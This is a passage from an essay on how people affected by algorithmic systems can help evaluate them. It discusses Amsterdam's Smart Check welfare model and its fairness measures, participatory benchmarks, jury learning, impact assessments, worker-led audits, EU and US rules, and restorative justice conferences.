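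The city limited what it could learn from the council by presenting a tool and asking for advice on it. Guo and colleagues report that Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, and other advocates thought welfare recipients had more pressing problems: living costs that rose faster than benefits, the duty to document every change in their circumstances, and the city's distrust of them. A better model would not have addressed the first two problems, and it might have made the third worse.

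### One model, four measures

The city tested its model carefully and let journalists check the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version, before the city tried to correct the model's bias. The table converts these results into numbers per 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. An application is "in order" if it did not warrant investigation.

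| Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who looks worse treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of 1,000 applicants did the model flag? | 346 (34.58%) | 530 (53.04%) | Non-Dutch |
| How many of 1,000 did it flag wrongly? | 137 (13.70%) | 177 (17.68%) | Non-Dutch |
| Of those whose applications were in order, how many did it flag? (false positive rate) | 137 of 530 (25.86%) | 177 of 403 (43.88%) | Non-Dutch |
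| Of those it flagged, how many did it flag wrongly? (false discovery rate) | 137 of 346 (39.60%) | 177 of 530 (33.33%) | Dutch |

Most rows suggest that the model wronged non-Dutch applicants, but by different amounts. It wrongly flagged 1.3 times as many non-Dutch applicants as Dutch ones, and among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The last row points the other way, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. A Dutch applicant under investigation could therefore complain that the city acted on weaker evidence against Dutch applicants.

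The city chose the second row and aimed for equal shares of wrongly flagged applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate more a measure of efficiency than of harm to vulnerable groups. This is a sensible way to turn a harm into an indicator, but it can leave non-Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure from 177 to 137, to match the Dutch one, it would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order (137 of 403), against 26% of the Dutch. A non-Dutch applicant might reasonably say that this wasn't what she meant by equal treatment, which is why the last of the six steps matters.

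Adopting all the measures at once would not have helped. For any group, the false positive rate equals

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *c*,

where *p* is the share of applications that warrant investigation, *d* is the false discovery rate and *c* is the share of the applications warranting investigation that the model catches. The table implies that *p* was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. Suppose a new model caught half of these cases in each group, and 40% of its flags were wrong in each group. It would then flag 30% of the Dutch applicants whose applications were in order and 49% of the non-Dutch. The city could equalise those rates by catching a smaller share of the non-Dutch cases, but that would be unequal in another way. Only a model that made no wrong flags, or caught nothing, would escape the problem. Anyone who made a veto of each kind of equality would therefore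 have ruled out every realistic model, and probably the caseworkers too.

Amsterdam's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare, far below the 47% and 60% in this sample, so these figures don't describe the city's ordinary applicants. The labels for which applications warranted investigation also came from human judgments, which may have been biased. If investigators had wrongly faulted 33 of the 354 non-Dutch applicants who count as correctly flagged, and made no such mistakes about the Dutch, the false discovery rates would be equal. The only row that shows Dutch applicants treated worse therefore depends heavily on those labels being correct.

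The choice of groups to compare also matters. The city corrected the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones, and it did the reverse for applications that were in order. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap widened between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants. The city told Guo and colleagues that its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Van der Vliet had helped found a group called Women on Welfare in the late 1970s, and someone with that background might well have suggested comparing parents with other applicants if the city had asked which groups to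 look at.

### What the council meant by disproportionate

None of these measures reflects the council's objection that the system was disproportionate. By the council's figure of 3%, 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent. A perfect model would flag exactly those 30 and make no mistakes about anyone, whatever their nationality, but it would still process the personal data of 970 other people. The council could raise the same objection to this model, because it objected to how much the city intruded on everyone to find a few fraudulent applications.

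An evaluator could try to build an indicator for that, such as the number of applicants without fraudulent claims whose data the city processes for each extra fraudulent claim it finds. If caseworkers alone would have found 20 of the 30, and the model finds 25, the city processes the data of 970 such applicants to find five more claims, or 194 per claim. This indicator at least measures the right kind of thing, and it would improve if the model got better. But an evaluator can't tell from it whether 194 is too many. The council also said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, which suggests that it had a veto in mind and might have rejected any number.

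In the Algorithm Register, the city used "proportionality" differently, to mean that the model should lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. That aim is worthwhile, and the council's members might share it, but the city could achieve it completely without answering their objection.

A court can weigh proportionality without a formula. Çapkurt describes a 2020 ruling in which a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national risk-profiling system, because it did not strike a "fair balance" between the public interest and the intrusion into private life. The court gave reasons that other people could examine. For example, the law did not say which facts justified treating someone as a higher fraud risk, and it did not inform citizens that SyRI had processed their data. A panel evaluating welfare software could reason in the same way. It might not side with the council,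 though. Çapkurt thinks the city did have a legal basis for Smart Check, since Dutch courts allow risk profiling in welfare investigations, but she couldn't say with certainty that it met human rights requirements. (She is vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, which Guo and colleagues list among the bodies that approved the project.)

Nobody used the opt-out during the pilot, but that is weak evidence that applicants didn't share the council's objection. Someone who needs welfare may worry that opting out looks suspicious, or may not have noticed the option.

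### Two accounts of the pilot

Accounts of the pilot differ. Çapkurt, citing the city's final evaluation, reports that the model assessed 1,582 applications, flagged 408, and was better than the manual process at picking out cases worth investigating. Goelzer also reports better performance and fewer false positives, with an inconclusive result on bias. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding something worth investigating barely changed. It also found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

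The disagreement about performance may come partly from what each side counted. After the model flagged an application, staff went through a checklist and could return it to ordinary handling, so a count of flags would be higher than a count of investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which would mean nobody could compare the two on the same applications. But Guo and colleagues describe a human reviewing each application alongside the model, so this is unclear. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the model's cut-off score too low, since more than half the cases in the training data had warranted investigation. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have fixed the bias.

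The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong, and half of the applicants were women. A gap of 22% would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six. On those assumptions, Lighthouse Reports could be right about the gap, and the city could also be right that it proved nothing.

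The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out bias with certainty. As Çapkurt observes, nobody ever can, and the question is how much bias is acceptable. The city had a criterion and an indicator but seems to have lacked a usable threshold. It could have decided beforehand that no group's share of wrong flags should be more than a fifth above another's, and calculated how many applications it would need to check this. It would then have seen that 1,582 applications might be too few.

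### Was the council right?

Later events only partly supported the council's objections, although it had advised stopping 20 months before the city did. Van der Vliet told Guo and colleagues that her group had opposed the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate. That general warning proved fairly accurate. But the council had specifically objected to variables such as year of birth, which the city removed. The bias that Lighthouse Reports found in the pilot was against women and Dutch nationals, and may have been partly chance.

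The pilot did not test the council's objection that the system was disproportionate. If the model had been accurate and unbiased, the council would still have objected on that ground, and the alderman would presumably have kept the system. The outcome therefore agrees with the council's advice but does not show that its main reason was right. A group that opposes every system of this kind will also be right about each one that fails. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. The council's advice would be stronger evidence of good judgment if it had approved another system that then worked well.

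Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, eventually came closer to the council's reasoning. In November 2023 he recommended stopping, partly because the city hadn't shown that the algorithm was necessary or useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. So a person didn't have to be on welfare to make much of the council's argument, though the council had made its version first.

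Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who in its own tests had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found the decision difficult for that reason. Van der Vliet answered that her group had always called the existing system discriminatory. Her position is consistent, but it means that the council's criteria should apply to the caseworkers as well. It also leaves open what else the city could have done with the estimated €500,000 it had spent, plus €35,000 for consultants. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether that money could have paid for more staff to make personal contact with residents.

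### Storing a concern as a test

The council's criticism of year of birth changed one version of the model, but a later developer could have put the variable back. For such cases, Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger", a machine-readable record that links each participant's contribution to the changes it led to, and each change to a test that developers can rerun on later versions. Software developers already do this when they fix a bug, keeping a test that will fail if the bug comes back.

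In Mushkani's worked example, residents at a planning workshop use an image generator to picture a waterfront promenade and notice that the images leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator records the prompt, the reason for the complaint, and the terms of consent and payment. The developers then require visible ramps and continuous paths, and store a fixed set of prompts with a scoring guide that the participants define. The next version passes this test, but a later one fails. The facilitator, acting as the community's steward, then issues a "capability voucher" that pauses image generation until the developers fix the problem and the model passes again. The people who contributed the test receive credit for catching the failure, and the organisation can convert that credit into payment.

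The idea addresses a gap that Mushkani found in the documents of four participatory urban AI projects. Only one project clearly stated its terms of compensation, and none fully documented how particular contributions had led to particular changes. The ledger is still a design, though. Mushkani has checked that sample entries fit the data format but reports no deployment in a public service. A voucher binds only an organisation that has agreed to honour it. The log makes later deletions detectable, but developers could leave out an inconvenient complaint when they first record a change, and someone would have to notice the omission without the log's help.

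Smart Check would have been a mixed case for the ledger. The objection to year of birth is easy to turn into a test: the evaluator changes only an applicant's year of birth and checks that the score stays the same. Any later version that used the variable would probably fail. A model could still pass while relying on a proxy for age, such as the number of past addresses, so the ledger would also need a test that compares wrong flags across age groups.

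That second test shows a difficulty with stored tests. The corrected model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally on the city's earlier data, but the pattern changed with the new applications in the pilot. The model would have kept passing a test that always used the old applications. Mushkani allows for scheduled audits as well as checks before release, and those audits could use fresh applications each time. The evaluator would then have to work out whether a worse result came from a change in the model or in who applies.

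Disproportion fits the ledger worst, because every version of Smart Check would fail in the same way. A steward could record the objection and ask for a pause, but in Mushkani's example a pause ends when the developers fix the problem. Here no fix would be possible, so the pause would amount to a ban. The city could have agreed beforehand to honour such a ban, but that would be a political decision about the council's power, which a better record of the council's concerns would not settle.

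### Are such criteria too subjective?

De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council about the benefits system. Remarks like this reflect a serious objection, that criteria based on people's experiences and feelings will depend on who is consulted and what happened to them. Two evaluators could then reach different verdicts on the same system, and an evaluation that nobody can repeat is not much use to a city or a regulator.

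A criterion can come from someone's feelings and still be easy to apply consistently. Ceylan may have been furious, but two evaluators who compare the same 50 files with the replies applicants received should get nearly the same count. Whether a model uses year of birth is a matter of fact, however strongly the council felt about it. The city's own numbers were also less objective than they looked. The city admitted that the labels it used to decide which applications warranted investigation were open to subjective interpretation. When it reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't fully reproduce its own data and results.

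Repeatability isn't enough. Truong and colleagues distinguish reliability (whether a measurement gives consistent results) from validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). They argue that nobody should use a measurement that lacks validity, however reliable it is. Counting the pages that a municipality sends to each applicant would be almost perfectly reliable, but the count wouldn't show Ceylan whether the important notes were among them.

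Some criteria need judgment, such as a requirement that applicants can understand the reasons for a flag. Evaluators can at least measure how much judges disagree. Suppose two welfare recipients each read the same 100 explanations, each calls 70 of them understandable, and they agree on 86. If they had judged independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 58 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, which here is (86 − 58)/(100 − 58), or 0.67. That is decent agreement, but discussing the 14 explanations they disagreed about and writing a clearer guide might improve it. If agreement stays near chance after several attempts, the criterion isn't ready to be used in decisions.

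A harder objection to answer is that another group of affected people might have supplied different criteria. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that communities affected by AI can have conflicting notions of fairness, but they point out that researchers now choose between fairness measures in an ad hoc way. Criteria chosen by experts therefore have the same problem, but knowing this doesn't help much when a regulator has to compare two cities' systems. The regulator could repeat the first three steps with a second group. If both groups asked to see their files and only one objected to the use of age, the regulator could report this in the published results. It could then keep the criteria fixed for everyone until the next round of evaluation and let people propose changes between rounds.

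Some testimony should be quoted rather than turned into a criterion. Ceylan's remark about people coming out of welfare more damaged than they went in may matter more than the demand to see the file. An evaluator could survey recipients about their wellbeing before and after, but the answers would depend on rent, illness and much else besides the software. The evaluator would probably do better to print the remark next to the scores than to invent a number for it.

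## Ways for affected people to take part, and how much power each gives

We can judge how much power a form of participation gives people by asking what they may change and whether anyone has to act on what they say. For example, a city could respond to Ceylan's demand to see the file by printing the demand in a report's appendix, or by refusing to buy any welfare software that doesn't meet it. Ceylan would have taken part in the evaluation in both cases, but would have much more power in the second.

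The range of issues people can address doesn't determine how binding their input is. Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to anything about Smart Check, including its existence, but the city could proceed anyway. Suppose the supermarket chain lets ten applicants set the lowest acceptable ratio between women's and men's selection rates, and signs a contract to respect it. If they choose 0.9, the chain can't buy the ranking tool, which scored about 0.8. The applicants would have more power than the council, but only over that ratio.

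### From informing to empowering

Most scales of participation treat the two questions as one. The best known is the "ladder" that Sherry Arnstein drew up in the 1960s for town planning, with "citizen control" at the top. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) mentions a five-level version for AI from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The table applies those levels to the ranking tool.

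| Level | What applicants might do | What the chain would owe them |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Read a notice that software ranks applications | A truthful notice |
| Consult | Fill in a questionnaire about fairness | Somebody to read the answers |
| Involve | Discuss draft criteria with the evaluators | An explanation of what the discussion changed |
| Collaborate | Write the criteria together with the evaluators | No changes without their agreement |
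| Empower | Decide on the criteria, and on whether to rank applicants at all | Compliance with their decision |

Delgado and colleagues use four levels of participation, from consulting people to letting them own the process. They apply these levels separately to why a project wants participation, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form participation takes. This is an improvement because a project can rank high in one respect and low in another. For example, applicants might meet the evaluators every week for a year but discuss only the wording of the rejection email.

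They don't assume that every project should aim for ownership, and that seems right for evaluations too. A patient may want a say in which errors in clinical notes count as serious without wanting to design the statistical test.

Mushkani, who designed the participation ledger, counts influence only if it is documented and can be linked to a change in a system or its governance. This is a good rule for keeping records, but it may be too strict as a definition because it would exclude applicants who examined a tool carefully and approved it without changes.

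### Users, data workers and everyone else

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on participatory design of AI systems and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80 projects. Only eight projects let them influence the model itself, for example by commenting on its features or decision threshold. Only eight involved them in order to shape the system's scope and purpose, and none of the 80 let them rule out AI.

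Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and researchers went back to the same people in only 18. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought that was better than nothing.

Later surveys suggest that the word "participatory" often refers to people other than third parties. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) looked at whom 37 projects had recruited; each could recruit more than one group. People who use the system's decisions took part in 24 projects, people who create or label data in 23, and the people the decisions are about in 14. One team designing a tool for healthcare workers left out patients, whose relationship to it was more indirect, like that of the patient whose allergy goes missing from the notes.

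Companies seem to do worse. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI. While 58% had involved typical users, only 11% had involved affected non-users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it. Kallina and colleagues also interviewed ten people, none of whom said their company had worked out a system's objectives together with users or affected non-users.

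*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, all with a documented way for people to influence decisions. Of these, 57 involved people in evaluation and 72 in governance, but only 9 in developing the model. These figures look more encouraging than those of Delgado and colleagues, but they can't show that practice has improved since 2023, because the catalogue's criterion excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted. The catalogue is more useful for finding examples, although only six of its projects are participatory audits and three share control of the system.

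### Test sets built from people's own reports

Affected people can supply the contents of a test without meeting those who run it. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of bias in language models based on an online survey of 295 LGBTQ+ adults. The researchers asked respondents which stereotypes had harmed them, with harm including distress, violence and lost opportunities. They read all the answers, picked out the recurring stereotypes and turned them into 182 phrases. They then combined these with names, pronouns, identities and 11 sentence templates to produce 45,540 pairs of sentences. Each pair applies the same stereotype to, say, a lesbian called Jessica and a straight woman called Jessica.

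The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the language model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype when it is about the LGBTQ+ person, so an unbiased model scores 50. Felkner and colleagues add up the log probabilities of only the words that both sentences share. Otherwise a model might score well just because "lesbian" is a rarer word than "straight".

The 20 models tested averaged 66.5, with scores from about 56 to 80. The average was 75.9 for sentences about asexual people and 60.0 for sentences that used the word "queer", a difference that would not show in a single figure for the whole community.

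They then trained 16 of the models further on either news articles or tweets about LGBTQ+ topics. Training on news lowered the average score from 66.5 to 57.2, and training on tweets lowered it to 49.5. Felkner and colleagues take this as evidence that a community's own words are especially useful for reducing bias. That may be so, although the test's short sentences also resemble tweets more than news. The 49.5 average also looks better than it is, because eight of the 16 models ended up below 50, meaning they now attached the stereotypes more readily to straight or cisgender people. Felkner and colleagues say that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means, and that LGBTQ+ people should help to decide.

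The respondents took part as people harmed by stereotypes, whether or not they used language models, so this is a fairly clear case of third parties contributing to an evaluation. Their power was limited to determining which stereotypes the test covers, while the researchers chose the indicator and the target of 50. The survey asked about harm in people's lives, not harm from AI, and the researchers inferred that a model that assigns a high probability to a hurtful sentence is likely to hurt someone. The researchers produced less biased copies of some small models, but no developer had to use the test.

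In a more recent test, *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), affected people had a larger role, both helping to define harm and deciding whether it had occurred. The Microsoft researchers drew up 12 categories of disability-related harm with disabled people and specialists in attacking AI systems to find their faults. They wrote 175 prompts, some innocent and some adversarial, about seven areas of life. Four evaluators with experience of disability then judged 525 responses.

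Kim, Tanase and Mallon report that standard safety evaluation caught blatant failures but missed subtle ones. They also found that whether a term is harmful depends on the culture and the time, so the answers to such a test will go out of date. Microsoft still decides whether to act on the results.

### Choosing who sits on a jury

Evaluators like these four may disagree. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. It argues, as Fazelpour and Fleisher do, for keeping such disagreements where appropriate. Someone still has to reach a verdict, so it matters who gets to vote on it.

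In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) offer a way to choose openly whose ratings count. They used thousands of people's toxicity ratings of online comments, on a scale from 0 to 4, to train a model that predicts how each person would rate a comment they hadn't seen. Whoever runs the system fills 12 jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The software draws matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with fresh draws and reports the median of the averages.

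The predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that gives one answer for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1, and the model predicts a rating of 1.5 from each woman on the jury and 0.7 from each man. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.1, so the comment counts as toxic. Replacing one woman with a man lowers the average to 1.03, and replacing a second lowers it to 0.97, which reverses the verdict.

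Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to design a jury for a fictional platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. Using these juries instead of the usual method changed 14% of the classifications.

The moderators had the power here, and they are closer to the supermarket chain in the ranking example than to the applicants. The "jurors" had rated some comments for an earlier dataset and had no further part in the verdicts. They heard no evidence, discussed nothing and couldn't decline to serve. A person insulted by a comment has no place on the jury unless she happens to be one of the raters.

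Predicted votes also become outdated as people's priorities change. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues about a project in which people trained models to allocate resources on their behalf, and many of them had different priorities by the end of the process. The simulated stakeholders that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used in 2026 are even further from real participation, because their vetoes aren't based on any actual person's ratings.

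WeBuildAI, an earlier project that Gordon and colleagues describe, gave participants a more active role. They built models of their own beliefs, and each model cast one vote in the group's decisions. An evaluator could also first use jury learning to find the comments where the jury's composition matters most, then give those comments to a panel whose members can talk to each other.

### Impact assessments that begin with vulnerable residents

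An impact assessment tries to establish whom a system will affect, and how, preferably before anyone relies on it. Data & Society, an American research institute, set up its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in 2023 to develop a version that organisations without large technical teams can carry out. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) gives the procedure, mainly for city staff:

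1. Identify community organisations whose members the system is likely to affect, and invite them.
2. Give each group a 90-minute introduction to AI.
3. Present the proposed system and spend an hour discussing people's hopes, expectations and concerns.
4. Analyse what they said.
5. Write a report, preferably publish it, and take it back to the groups.

The city gives participants gift cards, pays each organisation a fee, and provides interpreters and childcare. Ideally, it should start involving people while it is still deciding what problem to solve and can realistically drop the software.

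In an earlier version of the guide, Data & Society explain why vulnerable residents should come first. People in wheelchairs are the first to notice that a pavement has no dropped kerbs, but parents with pushchairs and delivery workers benefit when the city adds them. This is a good argument for harms that many people share. It works less well for harms that fall on one group, because homeowners gain nothing obvious when a city stops using cameras to find people who live in their cars. The better reason to ask those people is that they have the most to lose. (The 2026 version refers to "constituents" where the earlier one had "vulnerable residents", although it still recommends contacting those most likely to be affected.)

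San José, in California, tested cameras of roughly that kind, as Young and Kneese (2025) describe in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. In July 2023 the city council asked staff to find out whether object detection could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. A city vehicle with cameras drove through one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, dumped rubbish, tents and vehicles with people living in them. The Lab was already working with the city's privacy office on an assessment when *The Guardian* put the story on its front page.

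Residents had told the Lab they feared the city would use the system to punish people instead of helping them find housing. They asked what it was for, and whether the city was doing enough about rents. These questions were about whether to have the system at all, and an accuracy test wouldn't have brought them to light. But the Lab heard mostly from people working for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations that represent homeless people. The third parties with most at stake seem to have taken part mainly through representatives.

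After the article appeared, the city dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments from its goals and concentrated on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. It appears that the assessment supplied this alternative and the bad publicity gave the city a reason to adopt it. Young and Kneese, writing about their own organisation's project, say that such assessments rarely include anything that compels an organisation to act, and that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented concerns.

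They recommend reporting directly to senior officials, publishing early findings and briefing journalists. But an assessor who briefs journalists may lose the city's cooperation and therefore access to the system.

The Lab's method doesn't measure the changes that a system causes. The two sessions give a city a list of concerns, such as "you will use this to punish people", and somebody still has to turn each one into a criterion with an indicator and a threshold. It might help to take five minutes at the end of the second session to ask people what result would make them want the city to stop.

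### Audits by the people a system governs

Affected people can also collect evidence themselves. Around 2020, the American delivery company Shipt replaced a pay formula its workers knew with one it didn't disclose. Workers who suspected a pay cut pooled their pay records, and the researcher Dana Calacci helped them compare the old pay with the new.

A worker with only her own receipts can't easily tell a pay cut from a bad week, and even an accurate average from the company could mislead her. Suppose five workers each earned $100 for certain jobs under an old formula, and would earn $130, $120, $90, $85 and $85 for the same jobs under a new one. The average would rise from $100 to $102, but three of the five would lose at least a tenth of their pay. They could discover this only by pooling their records.

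Kim, Balloli and colleagues use Calacci's work as their main example of crowdsourcing that empowers people, because the data served a campaign that workers led. It is one of only five projects in their survey in which they found that participants, not researchers, started the recruitment. They count the participants as users, data creators and decision subjects at once. The workers use the company's app but have no control over the pay formula, so they are decision subjects in an evaluation of their pay.

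This audit of Shipt's pay formula gave participants more control over the evaluation than a survey or discussion session does. The workers could decide that the same work shouldn't pay less, choose what to compare, and publish the result without the company's permission. The audit gave them evidence for their campaign, but because they ran it independently, Shipt didn't have to respond or change its formula.

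The method also works only if people know that a system governs them and receive some record of what it does. Delivery workers have payslips, online forums and a shared employer, but the tenant scored by a landlord's software has none of these and would have to get her score from the landlord before she could compare it with anyone else's. The pilot projects of Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* include worker-led data collection on algorithmic wages, so the approach has at least spread beyond one company.

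### What law and standards require

A law could require companies and cities to act on what affected people say, but most current provisions are much weaker. In the United States, NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk recommends that organisations let affected communities report problems and appeal against outcomes, and that they incorporate this feedback into the measures they use to evaluate the system. This comes close to asking third parties what criteria the system should be judged by. However, the framework is voluntary, and organisations that follow it still decide which feedback to incorporate.

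The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it gives affected people more rights to information than to influence. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They have to describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it might do them and how people can complain. They don't have to consult those groups, although the Act's preamble suggests they could. The duty covers public bodies such as welfare offices, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It would not cover a supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applicants.

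Article 86 would help the rejected carer more. It lets a person ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. That meets the part of her criterion about finding out why, but not the part about having a human reread the application. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and welfare.

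The Act's chapter on voluntary codes of conduct does call for inclusive design through "the promotion of stakeholders' participation". Kallina and colleagues observe that such general wording leaves companies to look elsewhere for practical guidance. They examined 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and found that 26 of the organisations recommended participation as a way to rebalance decision power. Only 11% of practitioners in their survey gave a similar reason for involving stakeholders.

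Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, find provisions for affected people to take part in many recent laws and drafts. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to consult affected people as part of some impact assessments, though only "where appropriate". Colorado's law on facial recognition set up a task force that had to include representatives of affected groups. Under a 2024 draft of California's privacy rules, a business assessing risks may, but need not, consult consumers or organisations that represent the interests of consumers "or others", a term that could include third parties.

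Kaminski and Malgieri trace this vagueness to an odd alliance between racial justice campaigners and regulators. The campaigners wanted communities to control how the police use technology. The regulators were moving towards risk management, in which organisations handle their own risks under loosely worded rules. Both groups favour consulting affected people, but for different purposes. The resulting provisions tend to be soft, helping an organisation manage a system's risks but seldom letting a community refuse the system. Such a law would have changed little for Amsterdam's Participation Council, which the city did consult.

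They propose firmer legal duties and serious support for groups that lack the time or expertise to take part. They also want the law to give affected people rights they can exercise together, including a group right to contest an AI system already in use. A successful challenge would have to significantly affect the system's design, or even whether its deployer may keep using it.

A group right would fill a gap that individual rights leave. One rejected carer can ask for an explanation, and might get her own application reread, but the tool will still rank other carers low. With a group right, the carers' group could combine its twelve rejections, demand the full records and require the chain to fix the tool for everyone. The Shipt workers could similarly have required the company to respond to their figures.

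Someone would have to decide which groups may bring a challenge and who speaks for them. Kaminski and Malgieri would rely on both existing groups and new organisations.

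## What restorative justice adds to evaluation

A group right would let the carers challenge the ranking tool, but it doesn't settle what the supermarket chain owes the twelve members it has already rejected. They might want an explanation, an apology, a new review of their applications or a promise that the tool will change. An evaluator who only counts wrongful rejections won't learn whether they received any of this. Restorative justice responds to harm by starting from the needs of those harmed and the obligations of those responsible. Its advocates developed it for crime because they thought courts neglected victims.

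### Needs and obligations

In the 1970s, Mennonite communities in Ontario, and later in Indiana, began arranging for victims of crime to meet the offenders. Howard Zehr, who directed the first such programme in the United States, became one of the main theorists of restorative justice. In *The Little Book of Restorative Justice*, Zehr and Gohar (2003) acknowledge a debt to much older traditions, especially those of Native peoples in North America and New Zealand.

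On their account, a criminal court asks who broke which law and what the offender deserves. In restorative justice, the questions are who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet those needs. For the shopkeeper whom the police stopped by mistake, a court would ask whether the stop was lawful. The restorative questions would apply even if it was. He may need to know why the software matched his face, and he may want the police to tell his customers that he did nothing wrong. The police could speak to his customers, but explaining the match might require the software company.

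Zehr and Gohar list four needs that courts tend to neglect:

- information about what happened and why
- a chance to tell the story, often to the person who caused the harm
- some control over the process, since the offence took control away
- restitution or vindication

Restitution is partly symbolic, because an offender who pays for a broken window also accepts that the victim wasn't to blame. Forgiveness is optional. Zehr and Gohar avoid the word "mediation" because it suggests a dispute in which both sides may share the blame. Department of Justice Canada's *Principles of Restorative Justice* adds that victims' needs are to be met "as they see them", so an evaluator can't decide alone what those needs are.

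Punitive justice aims to impose consequences in proportion to the wrong, such as a fine for the police force. The shopkeeper might welcome the fine, but the money would go to the state. Transformative justice aims to change the conditions that allowed the harm, which would include reconsidering whether the police should scan everyone's face at all. Compensation alone would replace the shopkeeper's lost takings without anyone having to explain or admit anything. These approaches can overlap, and Zehr no longer regards restoration as the opposite of retribution.

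### What happens in a conference

The best-tested restorative practice is a face-to-face conference. Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2013), in *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A trained facilitator, often a police officer, talks to the offender and the victim separately, explains the process and asks whether each consents.
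2. The facilitator picks a time that suits the victim.
3. Everyone sits in a circle in a private room, including relatives and friends, and the facilitator introduces them by their connection to the crime.
4. The offender describes what he did.
5. The victim and the others describe the harm.
6. Everyone, including the offender, suggests how to repair it.
7. The facilitator writes up what they agree, and the offender signs it.
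8. The facilitator files the agreement with a court, the police or another body that can encourage the offender to keep it.

The meeting lasts one to three hours, sometimes longer. Participants discuss remedies only after the harm has been fully described, so the victim doesn't have to choose from remedies prepared by someone who hadn't heard the story.

Strang and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials, two in Canberra, seven in the United Kingdom and one in Indianapolis, with 1,879 offenders and 734 interviewed victims. In every trial, the victim and offender had agreed to meet before the researchers assigned their case to a conference or to ordinary handling. Some conferences replaced prosecution and others were held in addition to it.

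| Victims who … | Trials | Assigned to a conference | Ordinary handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| were satisfied with how their case was handled | Canberra | 60% | 46% |
| were satisfied with how their case was handled | United Kingdom | 72% | 60% |
| were satisfied with how their case was handled | Indianapolis | 92% | 68% |
| received an apology | Canberra | 72% | 19% |
| received an apology they thought sincere (burglary) | United Kingdom | 57% | 7% |
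| would harm the offender if they had the chance (violent crime) | Canberra | 9% | 45% |
| expected the offender to target them again | Canberra | 5% | 18% |

Offenders assigned to a conference also had fewer new convictions or arrests over the next two years in nine of the ten trials. The combined effect was small, at 0.155 standard deviations. According to the John Howard Society's *Research shows modest advantages for restorative justice*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 27 studies similarly found that victims and offenders were more satisfied and reoffending fell slightly, but that the evidence as a whole was limited.

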